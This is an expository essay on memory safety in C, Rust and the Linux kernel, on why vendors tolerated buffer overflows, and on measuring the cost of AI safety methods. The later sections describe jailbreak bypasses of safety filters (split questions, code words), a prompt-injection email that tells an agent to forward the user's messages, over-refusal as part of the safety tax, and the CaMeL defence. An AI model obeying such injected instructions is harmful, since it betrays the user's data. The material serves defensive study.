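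In *Re: Rust kernel policy*, dated 20 February, Torvalds (2025) settled how much authority C maintainers have over Rust code. They may ignore Rust, and when they change their C code, the Rust developers must repair the wrappers. But maintainers who ignore Rust have no say over it, and they cannot forbid Rust code from using their functions. This policy gives most of the work of connecting the two languages to the developers who want Rust. C developers still have some of that work, because the C and Rust code must work together in each release.

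Linux kernel maintainers declared the Rust experiment a success in December 2025. According to LWN's account of their meeting, in *Leading items*, the amount of Rust in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year, and millions of Android devices were already running some of it. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, said his part of the kernel was "about a year away" from refusing new drivers in C. Others had reservations about support for less common processors, and Airlie thought the core of the kernel should not depend on Rust for another year or two.

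Rust lost its experimental label in Linux 7.0, as Leemhuis noted when the change went in. By then Kroah-Hartman, once a sceptic, was recommending Rust over C for the kernel's future. But connecting Rust to the kernel's C code still creates work. In November 2026 Vitaly Wool proposed a Rust driver that uses memory as if it were a disk. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Rust-Powered RAM Disks Move Closer to the Linux Kernel* that Wool had to submit new wrappers along with the driver, and that the driver had not yet been accepted into the kernel.

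### Translating C automatically

Automatic translation would avoid both the expense of a manual rewrite and the long wait for old flaws to dwindle. A tool called c2rust already translates C into Rust. Wallach gives the example of a three-line C program that greets the user by name. c2rust turns it into more than 30 lines of Rust, with the main part marked unsafe. The Rust version behaves exactly like the original, including crashing when the user gives no name, so this kind of translation does not remove the vulnerability class.

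DARPA's *TRACTOR* programme, short for Translating All C to Rust, aims to produce translations as good as the work of a skilled Rust programmer. It combines AI language models with tools that analyse code both as written and as it runs. Six teams began work in June 2025, and one of them, drawn from four universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). By early 2026 the teams had completed tests on small programs written for the tests, and Wallach thought it was too early to say which team was ahead.

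Safe translation is hard partly because C lets any number of pointers change the same data. A translator often has to reorganise the data to satisfy Rust's rule about readers and writers, and that can affect code throughout the program. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) explain that tools that translate one function at a time struggle to test an unfinished translation, because its functions cannot yet run as part of the whole program. An earlier AI agent handled complete programs of up to a few thousand lines. Wang and colleagues built an agent called Reboot for larger and more tangled programs, specifically interpreters, which run code written in other languages.

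Even a good translation needs evidence that it is correct. The usual test gives the old and new programs the same inputs and compares their outputs, but old programs often have few tests, and sometimes the only description of what a program should do is its code. Wallach describes a C program that copies a password into an array of eight characters. A long password overwrites the variable that records a successful login, so an attacker can get in without knowing the correct password. Google's Gemini model translated the program into safe Rust without the flaw. The two versions should therefore give different outputs on some inputs.

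The C program is wrong even for the correct password, which has eight characters. C adds a zero byte at the end, so the copy overflows by one byte. The C standard therefore does not define what the program should do when someone logs in properly, and a tester has to decide what the programmer meant. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes work at Intel on large-scale testing of whether translations are equivalent.

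### Large ports by AI agents

AI agents had meanwhile moved whole products to Rust, though from languages other than C. Bun (2026) is a program for running and packaging JavaScript. It was originally written in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, much as in C. AI agents ported its 535,000 lines in 11 days, by Botmonster Tech's count. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, did much of the work with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

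GitHub ported the software that runs its Copilot coding agents from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in three months. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) believes a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before AI agents. Headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, a claim that *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) questions.

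Taken literally, the headline figure is 15 cents a line. Wallach's estimate of $1,000 is more than 6,000 times as much, but the two figures measure different things. The $120,000 leaves out the engineer's pay and any time colleagues spent on review and testing. TypeScript is also already memory-safe, so GitHub's agents did not have to work out which part of the program should free each object. Bun's port is the closer parallel to C. Both cases show that producing the new code has become cheap, so checking it is now a larger share of the cost. Botmonster Tech concludes that one person with AI agents can now port a big project if it has good tests. Many old C programs lack them.

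The speed of a port is also little evidence of its safety. According to Arvinte and Cornelius, Rust's guarantee holds only if a program uses no unsafe code, either directly or in the libraries it depends on. An agent trying to reproduce the old behaviour could copy the original's pointers into unsafe blocks, as c2rust does, and still pass every test. Anyone buying a translation for security would need to know how much unsafe code it contains and who has reviewed it.

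### 2060 or 2035

In his 2026 talk, Rebert tentatively suggested that the move to memory-safe software would take until 2060. He asked whether AI could bring the date forward to 2035 by making software development 10 to 100 times faster. His other reasons for optimism were the half-life of vulnerabilities and the low overhead of spatial hardening.

Under the decay formula, a program with 1,000 hidden flaws in 2026, a half-life of three years and no new flaws would still have 125 in 2035, but probably none by 2060. Waiting is therefore enough to meet a 2060 deadline, provided that people keep looking for flaws, but meeting a 2035 deadline would require replacing or containing most of the old code. The ports of 2026 make that more plausible than it was when the only option was the one covered by Wallach's trillion-dollar estimate. However, nobody has yet ported a large C system with poor tests,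 such as an operating system, as quickly.

Rebert expects some C and C++ to survive even a "Great Rewrite", including parts of the kernel and some open-source libraries. Operating systems and firmware, the software built into devices, have to control hardware that does not follow a programming language's rules. Browsers are also difficult because their JavaScript engines generate machine code as they run. Rewriting such an engine in Rust would protect the engine's own code, but the Rust compiler could not check the code the engine generates.

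## Why industry tolerated known vulnerability classes for decades

Some programmers were checking array bounds in the early 1960s, and a written account from 1972 describes an attack that exploited a missing check. Yet most C and C++ programs went without such checks for another half-century. Slow tools and expensive rewrites explain part of the delay, but some security researchers argue that many vendors had little reason to adopt even a cheap fix.

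### What people knew, and when

In 1963 the British computer maker Elliott Brothers delivered an ALGOL 60 compiler that checked every array index against both limits while a program ran. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) recalled that the company later asked its customers whether they wanted an option to turn off the checks to make finished programs faster. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often index errors occurred in everyday use and that missing one could be disastrous. Hoare added that in any respectable branch of engineering, omitting such a precaution would have been illegal long ago.

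*Why is memory safety still a concern?* (Hassan, 2020) dates the first documented overflow attack to a 1972 study by James P. Anderson for the US Air Force. In one operating system, a function that copied small amounts of data between system and user memory did not check the addresses properly. A user could therefore copy instructions over part of the operating system and take control of the machine.

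Overhead was already an obstacle to security. Operating systems of that period often gave a program disk space that still held another user's data, sometimes including passwords. Erasing the space after each use would have solved the problem, but it slowed the computer, and most users would not accept the delay.

The Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, brought the danger to public attention on 2 November 1988. It spread to thousands of machines and disrupted the Internet for many days, according to Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*. One way in was a network service that read a line of text like this:

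```c
char line[512];
gets(line);      /* copies the whole line, however long it is */
```

The C function `gets` reads input into an array without checking the array's length. The Morris worm sent more than 512 characters to a program that used `gets` to fill a 512-character array, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory. C had a safer function, `fgets`, which takes the array's length and stops reading when the array is full. The extra check takes almost no time, yet the C standard kept `gets` until 2011.

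In 1996 the online magazine Phrack published *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* by Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One. The guide explained how to write past the end of a local array and make a function return to an address of the attacker's choice. It became one of the best-known explanations of the attack, and software companies could hardly claim after that that the method was obscure.

### When a vendor pays for a fix

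A simple decision rule makes it easier to compare the explanations for the delay. A vendor that considers only its own accounts pays for a fix if:

C < s × Δp × L + R

C is the fix's cost to the vendor, and L is the total loss if an attack succeeds. The vendor bears a share s of that loss, and the fix lowers the chance of a successful attack by Δp. R is the value of any sales the fix brings in and any penalties it avoids.

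Suppose a fix would cost a vendor $10 million and lower the chance of a $1 billion loss by five percentage points. The vendor would bear a tenth of the loss, and the fix would bring no extra sales. The vendor's expected gain is 0.1 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $5 million, so it doesn't make the fix. Society would avoid $50 million in expected losses, five times the cost of the fix.

The vendor would break even if it bore 20% of the loss, if the fix brought in $5 million of sales, or if engineers halved its cost. Each of the usual explanations for the delay affects a different part of the calculation:

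| Explanation | Effect on the vendor's decision |
|---|---|
| Other people bore the losses | s is small |
| Buyers could not judge security or ask for it clearly | R is small |
| Fixes slowed programs | C is large, and slower products may lose sales |
| Existing code would need changes | C is large |
| Partial defences seemed to work | Δp looks small |

Vendors have to estimate all these numbers, and a vendor that overestimates C will reject worthwhile fixes. Carruth thinks this happened with bounds checks.

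### Losses that fell on other people

Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that poor incentives cause at least as much insecurity as poor technology. He gave the example of cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, US banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while US banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security.

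These countries differ in other ways, so the rule about proof may not explain the whole gap. But the comparison shows that a company can spend a lot on security and still do it badly if somebody else pays for the failures.

Software users can also lack a reason to pay for security that mainly protects others. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers using them against Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines to air pollution, because the people who connect them to the Internet do not bear all the consequences.

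Watson and colleagues apply the argument to memory safety. A vendor that skips a structural fix saves money immediately. The losses come later and fall on many people, and vendors have generally not been liable for them. Customers then buy separate security products to protect the faulty software, much as drivers once bought kits to fix badly designed cars. These products can add risks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a widespread outage, which Watson and colleagues list among the consequences of memory-safety errors.

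Hoare's customers, who kept the checks, fit this explanation well. They ran their own programs, so they bore the slowdown and would also have borne the losses from wrong results if the checks had been removed, which means s was close to 1 for them.

Because Google runs its own servers, it bore much of the loss from attacks on them long before it made bounds checks the default there in 2024, so its share of the loss cannot explain why it waited. A fall in the checks' performance overhead, or in what engineers believed it was, explains the timing better. Incentives probably matter more for companies that sell software for others to run.

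Spectre is also a partial exception, because processor and operating-system makers introduced mitigations within months, even though many of the computers at risk belonged to their customers.

### Buyers who could not tell the difference

Customers often don't reward vendors for security fixes, though such rewards might persuade a vendor that bears none of the losses to pay for them. Anderson explains why with the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers at first offer $2,000, the average value. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain for sale. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

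If a company spends $10 million on memory safety but buyers cannot distinguish its product from an unsafe rival, they will not pay more for it. Anderson also points out that managers often choose products they know are inferior from big suppliers, because this makes the managers less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong.

Security can reduce a vendor's sales. In the 1990s, operating systems competed for programmers because more applications attracted more users, and strict security rules made applications harder to write. Getting to market first gave a company a large advantage, so Anderson considered it perfectly rational to ship early and correct the faults by the third version. A vendor in such a market might refuse a security fix even if it cost nothing to build.

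Watson and colleagues add that buyers who care about memory safety have no shared, technology-neutral vocabulary for requiring it in a contract or checking the result. A government department, for example, might want a product with strong memory safety, whether the supplier achieves it with Rust, CHERI or something else. Buyers lack an accepted way to request even common defences such as stack cookies.

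Watson and colleagues propose standards with several levels of assurance. One of their example rules would require strong memory safety in all network equipment shipped after 2034. Some of these researchers develop CHERI and would benefit from such a rule, although their proposal would also accept competing technologies.

A standard may not be enough if vendors can choose who tests their products. Anderson describes how government evaluation of secure products changed when vendors began choosing and paying the evaluators. Vendors then had a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions, and none of the half-dozen or so disputed evaluations Anderson was involved in was satisfactory. A memory-safety label would have the same weakness under the same arrangement.

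The lack of a standard also explains recent years better than earlier decades. In 2013, buyers could not have obtained most of the protections that Szekeres and colleagues compared, no matter how precisely they worded their contracts. Google and Apple later adopted bounds checks without a standard, because each could inspect its own code and measure the result.

### A preference for speed

Java, Python, Go and Rust all check array bounds by default, and Google (2024) calls C++ a notable exception among modern languages. The software industry was therefore generally willing to accept bounds checks, and resistance was concentrated in C and C++, which people chose when they wanted the most speed.

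*C and C++ Prioritize Performance over Correctness* (Cox, 2023) traces how this preference grew. As far as Cox can tell, the first C standard, from 1989, never used speed as a reason for making behaviour undefined. It left operations undefined because they were errors or because they gave different results on different computers. Signed integer overflow, for example, was undefined because some old machines represented negative numbers in an unusual way. Those machines disappeared, but by then compiler writers were using the rule to make programs faster.

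A proposal for C++20 would have made signed integers wrap around on overflow, as programmers generally expect. It met strong resistance, and the revised version left overflow undefined. The revision listed performance as the first reason and also cited data from Google suggesting that over 90% of overflows are bugs that wrapping would not fix. Cox argued that, by the same figure, wrapping could still have made up to 10% of the affected programs correct.

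Cox also found that compilers did not give some warnings that would not have slowed the finished program. A programmer might write "if (x + 100 < x)" to detect an overflow. Clang deletes this test because signed overflow is undefined, and Cox could find no option that reports the deletion. Measured slowdowns alone cannot explain this, and it looks more like a habit of giving correctness less attention.

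Cox has known compiler writers who were excited about making programs 0.1% faster. By that standard, the 0.30% slowdown from bounds checks at Google is noticeable. Yet when Google turned the checks on, only five services opted out entirely. The engineers who ran the services seem to have cared less about a small slowdown than the culture around the language would suggest.

Cox worked on Go and is not a neutral judge of C++, but he accepts that speed is worth very large sums to some users and that prioritising it may be right for them. The C++ committee has since addressed one of his main examples. Sutter (2025) notes in *Trip report* that C++26 no longer treats reading an uninitialised variable as undefined behaviour, and that it adds the hardened library.

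### Code that was too expensive to leave

Hassan lists speed first among five reasons C and C++ have survived. The others are communication, completeness, maturity and existing code. Even programs in safe languages often depend on older code, because the software that runs Java, JavaScript or Python is frequently written in C or C++. Watson and colleagues think replacing all of this code is probably impossible in practice.

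Switching costs also lock customers in. If moving to a safer rival would cost a company $50,000 in new software and training, the company will stay with its present supplier unless it expects the move to save more than that. The supplier may therefore lose very few sales over poor security, which makes R small even when buyers know how bad the product is.

Compatibility is the most likely reason the C standard kept gets for 23 years after the Morris worm. Speed was not a serious reason to keep the function, and a safer replacement, fgets, was available before the worm. But fgets needs an extra argument and handles the end of a line slightly differently, so programmers would have had to edit every program that used gets.

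People kept writing new code in C and C++ partly because they had few good alternatives. Someone starting an operating system in 1995 had far fewer than someone starting one in 2025. Existing code doesn't explain the choice, since Android's developers moved much of their new work to Rust while leaving most of the old code alone. Watson and colleagues slightly overstate the lack of alternatives when they say that developers of fast, low-level software had no memory-safe language until Rust became a practical option in the past decade. Ada, a language from the early 1980s, checked array bounds and could control hardware, although programmers who freed memory by hand could still make temporal errors.

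### Defences that looked good enough

Vendors did not ignore memory errors. They added defences that made attacks harder, and attackers found ways round them. Hassan's timeline gives the dates:

| Defence | Year | Way round it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable stack | 1997 | Reusing functions already in the program's libraries | 1997 |
| Stack cookies | 1998 | Overflows in memory outside the stack | 1998 |
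| Address randomisation | 2001 | Leaks that reveal the addresses | 2002 |
| Non-executable memory enforced by the processor | 2003 | Return-oriented programming | 2007 |

Return-oriented programming runs code already in the program. The attacker finds short pieces of code that each end with a return instruction and puts their addresses on the stack in the order they should run. Each return then jumps to the next piece, so the attacker can build a new program without adding any instructions.

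Each defence reduced the apparent benefit of a structural fix. If stack cookies block half of the attacks in the earlier example, the fix lowers the chance of loss by only 2.5 percentage points, and the vendor's expected gain falls from $5 million to $2.5 million. If attackers later learn to bypass the cookies, the gain returns to $5 million, but the vendor may not recalculate.

According to Szekeres and colleagues, real attacks had shown by 2013 that every common protection could fail. Attackers compromised Chrome, one of the most secure browsers written in C++, four times in the 2012 hacking contests. Watson and colleagues report that the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities stayed roughly constant for over two decades, despite extensive code review and heavy spending on bug-finding tools.

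A calculation in Anderson's 2001 paper helps explain why finding bugs one at a time achieved so little. In his example, a product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. Anderson printed the defender's figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his assumptions give the smaller figures, which strengthen his argument.

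A single change might remove many bugs at once. If half of a system's bugs were stack overflows, a new compiler could perhaps eliminate them all. A bug an attacker had found would then have a 50% chance of disappearing, compared with about 1% for each year of the defender's testing. The calculation wrongly assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, but it shows why removing a whole class of bugs can achieve far more than a long list of patches.

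It is unclear from the dates what vendors believed. Some may have thought the partial defences were sufficient, while others may have known their limits and chosen them because they barely slowed programs. Either way, vendors could offer customers some protection while putting off the fix that would have slowed programs more.

### Was it reasonable at the time?

There is a good case that industry's tolerance of known vulnerability classes was reasonable. In 2013, SoftBound with CETS, which gave C full memory safety, had an average overhead of 116%. A company with 1,000 fully occupied servers would have needed 1,160 more. At $5,000 per server per year, that is $5.8 million annually, plus the work of recompiling every library. Google's bounds checks protect much less, but their 0.30% overhead would require only three extra servers, or $15,000 a year. A company that rejected SoftBound with CETS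 and later adopted Google's checks may have applied the same standard to both.

The threat was also smaller at first. The attack described in 1972 required someone who could already run programs on the machine. Few computers accepted connections from outsiders, so an organisation could rely on vetting its staff. As networks grew, so did the number of possible attackers and the losses they could cause. Tolerating the flaw was much easier to defend in 1975 than in 2005.

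This defence works better for full memory safety than for bounds checks alone. Hoare's customers kept bounds checks enabled on a machine with so little memory that a program one word too long could not run. Their choice shows that some users would accept the slowdown even on very limited hardware, although they may have been unusually careful and their programs were different from a modern browser or server.

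It also justifies only the vendors' decisions, not the result for everyone else. In the $10 million example, the vendor acts sensibly, but society still loses far more than the fix would have cost. And if Carruth is right, bounds checks had high overhead partly because they were left off.

### What has raised the pressure

In 2019 Microsoft reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory-safety errors, and in 2020 Chromium's developers found a similar share among their serious security bugs. Watson and colleagues put the figure at around two thirds of critical vulnerabilities in major systems including Windows, Linux, Android and iOS. These figures help justify a structural fix by showing how many flaws it might remove at once. They do not mean that memory errors cause 70% of losses, since attackers also steal passwords and trick employees.

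The US National Security Agency advised developers to move to memory-safe languages in 2022. In December 2023, the cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, including agencies in four other countries, asked software makers to publish plans for the move. The White House issued its own report two months later. CISA and the FBI later suggested that makers of existing products have a plan by 1 January 2026, but companies faced no penalty for missing that date.

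The White House report is now on an archived website, but CISA and the NSA published new guidance on memory-safe languages in June 2025, after the administration that issued most of the earlier advice had left office. In January 2026, however, the White House budget office withdrew a rule requiring federal agencies to collect statements about secure development from their software suppliers. Each agency now decides what evidence to ask for. US policy therefore still favours memory safety but gives vendors little financial reason to provide it.

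European law comes closer to changing vendors' incentives. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to design digital products securely, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already using began on 11 September 2026, and the Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

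For a company with a turnover of €4 billion, the largest fine is €100 million. If a structural fix lowered the chance of that fine by six percentage points, R would be €6 million. With the earlier figures converted to euros, the vendor's expected benefit would rise from €5 million to €11 million, enough to justify the €10 million fix. However, the act does not explicitly require memory safety. A vendor that keeps its C code and patches it promptly might comply, in which case the fix would not prevent any fine.

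Patching protects customers only if the vendor has found the flaw and the customers can install the update. Watson and colleagues note that memory-safety vulnerabilities can remain for years in unpatched or unpatchable systems. A product that shipped with the structural fix would protect those customers without an update.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive raises the vendor's share of some losses. It treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not a company's lost business, so a factory shut down by ransomware would still need another legal basis to recover its losses.

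## Experiments that measure the cost of making AI systems safer

Engineers measure the overhead of a bounds check by running the same program with and without it. AI researchers measure an alignment tax similarly, by testing a system before and after they make it safer. Some of their methods train the model to behave better. Others leave the model unchanged and add filters that block harmful requests or answers. A few redesign the system around the model so that a class of harm cannot occur, whatever text the model produces. Only these redesigns resemble structural fixes, because training and filters can both miss cases.

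### Training with human feedback

The earliest measurements used a very simple method. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations before each test question so that the model would continue in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. On two tests of writing Python code, the conversations made the smaller models significantly worse but the two largest models better.

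The conversations slightly lowered scores on a test of language prediction, regardless of model size. Changing the format of the test questions altered the scores by much more, so an alignment tax of a point or two can be hard to distinguish from an effect of the test's design.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model, showed larger losses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained it in three steps:

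1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The researchers trained the first model further, rewarding answers that the second model scored highly.

This made the model better at following instructions but worse at some older tests. The researchers then mixed text from GPT-3's pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of writing, into the third step. The table gives the largest model's scores out of 100 when each question came with a few solved examples.

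| Test | GPT-3 | After feedback training | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining text worked less well on questions without solved examples. On DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the remedy raised it only to 15.2. The remedy also reduced the performance tax at the expense of a higher development tax, because it took eight pretraining examples for every round of feedback training, which doubled the training time.

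The development tax was still small. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3, although this figure leaves out experiments and salaries. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so for customers who wanted a model that followed instructions, the training was a net benefit. Ouyang and colleagues still cared about the lower scores on older tests, because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

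### Safety training for reasoning models

Researchers now often measure the tax as the drop in a test score after safety training, as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does. The largest recent losses come from reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version, each response was a refusal after a short, fixed piece of reasoning, and in the other, each response included a long chain of reasoning. They then measured the model's average score across two mathematics tests, AIME24 and MATH500, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also tested it on 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the training data.

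| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on long safe responses | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The refusal training lowered its score on AIME24 from 12 correct answers out of 30 to 4. This training took only ten minutes on eight processors, so the method's main drawback was the loss of reasoning ability rather than the development effort.

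Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, gave similar results for short refusals, losing about 15 points each on GPQA. The long responses had more varied effects. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point on GPQA, but still gave harmful answers to 42% of the harmful questions, down from 51%. LIMO-32B lost eight points and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues' experiment does not support their general conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable. They trained only on safety examples, without mixing in reasoning problems, although mixing in older material had recovered much of InstructGPT's loss. Other researchers have since proposed ways to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the parameters most important for reasoning fixed during safety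 training. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes picking training examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for responses whose quality can be verified.

Some recent methods have much smaller losses. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports results for a safety method on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On four tests of general ability, score changes ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3.0, with an average loss of 0.6. All four models also improved by at least nine points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added alignment material during pretraining instead of afterwards, and average scores fell by 2 to 4 points. They suspected that changes in the order of the training data caused some of the variation.

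A model can also become less useful by refusing to answer. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares 26 models on questions about culture. Safety training made models refuse more of the sensitive questions but did not make their remaining answers less accurate. A test that scores only the answers given would have missed the whole tax. Among the 17 safety-trained models of known size, larger models did not have a reliably lower tax, unlike in the 2021 coding tests. The two experiments measured different losses, so they do not contradict each other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about research on the tax in general and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together.

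### Filters around the model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks from extracting instructions for making weapons of mass destruction. One filter checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. Both are language models trained on examples that another model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

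The system refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts with the filters, compared with 14% without them. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary users' requests that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points.

Attackers could still get past these filters by splitting a harmful question into pieces, or by having the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the older filters. They reduced the computation in two stages.

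The researchers first put a smaller filter, which needed less computation, in front of the larger one. Many false alarms were tolerable because the small filter sent suspicious conversations to the larger one instead of refusing them. Only about 10% of conversations needed the second check. The researchers then replaced the small filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already calculated while writing its answer. In one of their examples, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small separate filter needs about 8 billion.

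| Filter system | Computing (older filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older filters added 23.7% to the computing a model needs, a system that needs 3.5% as much computing as those filters adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar estimate of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same filters would add a larger percentage to a smaller model, because the smaller model would need less computing.

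The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older filters, it refused only 0.073% of requests, which would make the fall about a third. The result for serious weaknesses is also uncertain, because testers found only one such weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system. If that system had been as weak as the older filters, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

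The fall in computing overhead is much too large to be an accident, and the engineers achieved it within about a year. A probe adds little computation because it reuses existing numbers, just as Google's bounds checks use the length a vector already stores. But a probe only estimates how likely a conversation is to be harmful and will sometimes be wrong, while a bounds check stops every out-of-range index it covers.

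### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account or a web browser. Suppose a stranger sends an email telling the agent to forward all the user's messages to another address. The agent receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text, so it may follow the instruction in the email. This attack, called prompt injection, resembles the early attacks on memory, in which a program ran instructions that an attacker had supplied as data.

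Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, thinks training and filters are the wrong defence against it. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate because attackers will search for the other 1%. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed an alternative that Google DeepMind researchers had described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL uses two language models and an ordinary program, called an interpreter, that controls what passes between them.

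In one of Willison's examples, the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. Slightly simplified, CaMeL handles the request with code like this:

```python
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

1. The "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes this program. It has not received the email, so nothing in the email can affect which steps it writes.
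2. The interpreter runs the first line. It stores the email in the variable "message" and labels it as untrusted. The privileged model never receives the contents.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the "quarantined" model, which looks for Bob's address. This model cannot use any tools. If the email tells it to forward the user's messages, it has no means of doing so.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from an untrusted email.
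5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a security policy. For example, it may send email only to addresses the user already trusts, and ask the user about any other address.

The policy is necessary because a malicious email could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The two-model design Willison proposed in 2023 lacked these labels and policies and had this weakness.

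CaMeL's separation of the two models gives an agent a form of control-flow integrity, the protection that keeps a program on permitted paths through its code. Its labels and policies also limit where data can go. CaMeL is therefore a structural fix for a class of attack, as long as its interpreter and policies are correct. Someone has to write and maintain those policies, and users who see too many approval requests may start accepting them all.

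### What CaMeL costs

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. An undefended agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 83.0% of the tasks when nobody attacked it. The published figure for the CaMeL defence is 53.6%, a loss of 29.4 percentage points. CaMeL also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

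Under attack, CaMeL completed 54.5% of its tasks, compared with 50.0% for the undefended agent. None of the attacks on CaMeL succeeded, while the undefended agent carried out the attacker's instructions 57.7% of the time. In a sufficiently hostile environment, CaMeL therefore slightly improves task completion, but most users would probably compare the agents when no one is attacking.

Token use and running time vary widely between experiments. In *AttriGuard* (2026), tasks under attack took an average of 165 seconds with CaMeL on a Gemini model, compared with 11 seconds for the undefended agent. On a Llama model, they took 105 seconds instead of 14. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the delay to the privileged model writing a whole program, the interpreter running it under restrictions, the model rewriting it if there is an error, and the additional calls to the quarantined model.

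CaMeL also needs better tool documentation than an ordinary agent does. An ordinary agent can call a tool and choose its next step based on the result. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles the result without receiving it, so someone must describe in advance exactly what each tool returns. This work is done once per tool, much like annotating pointers for Apple's C extension.

CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for more capable models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models are probably better at writing a complete program in advance, but five models are too few to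 establish how fast the loss will shrink as models improve.

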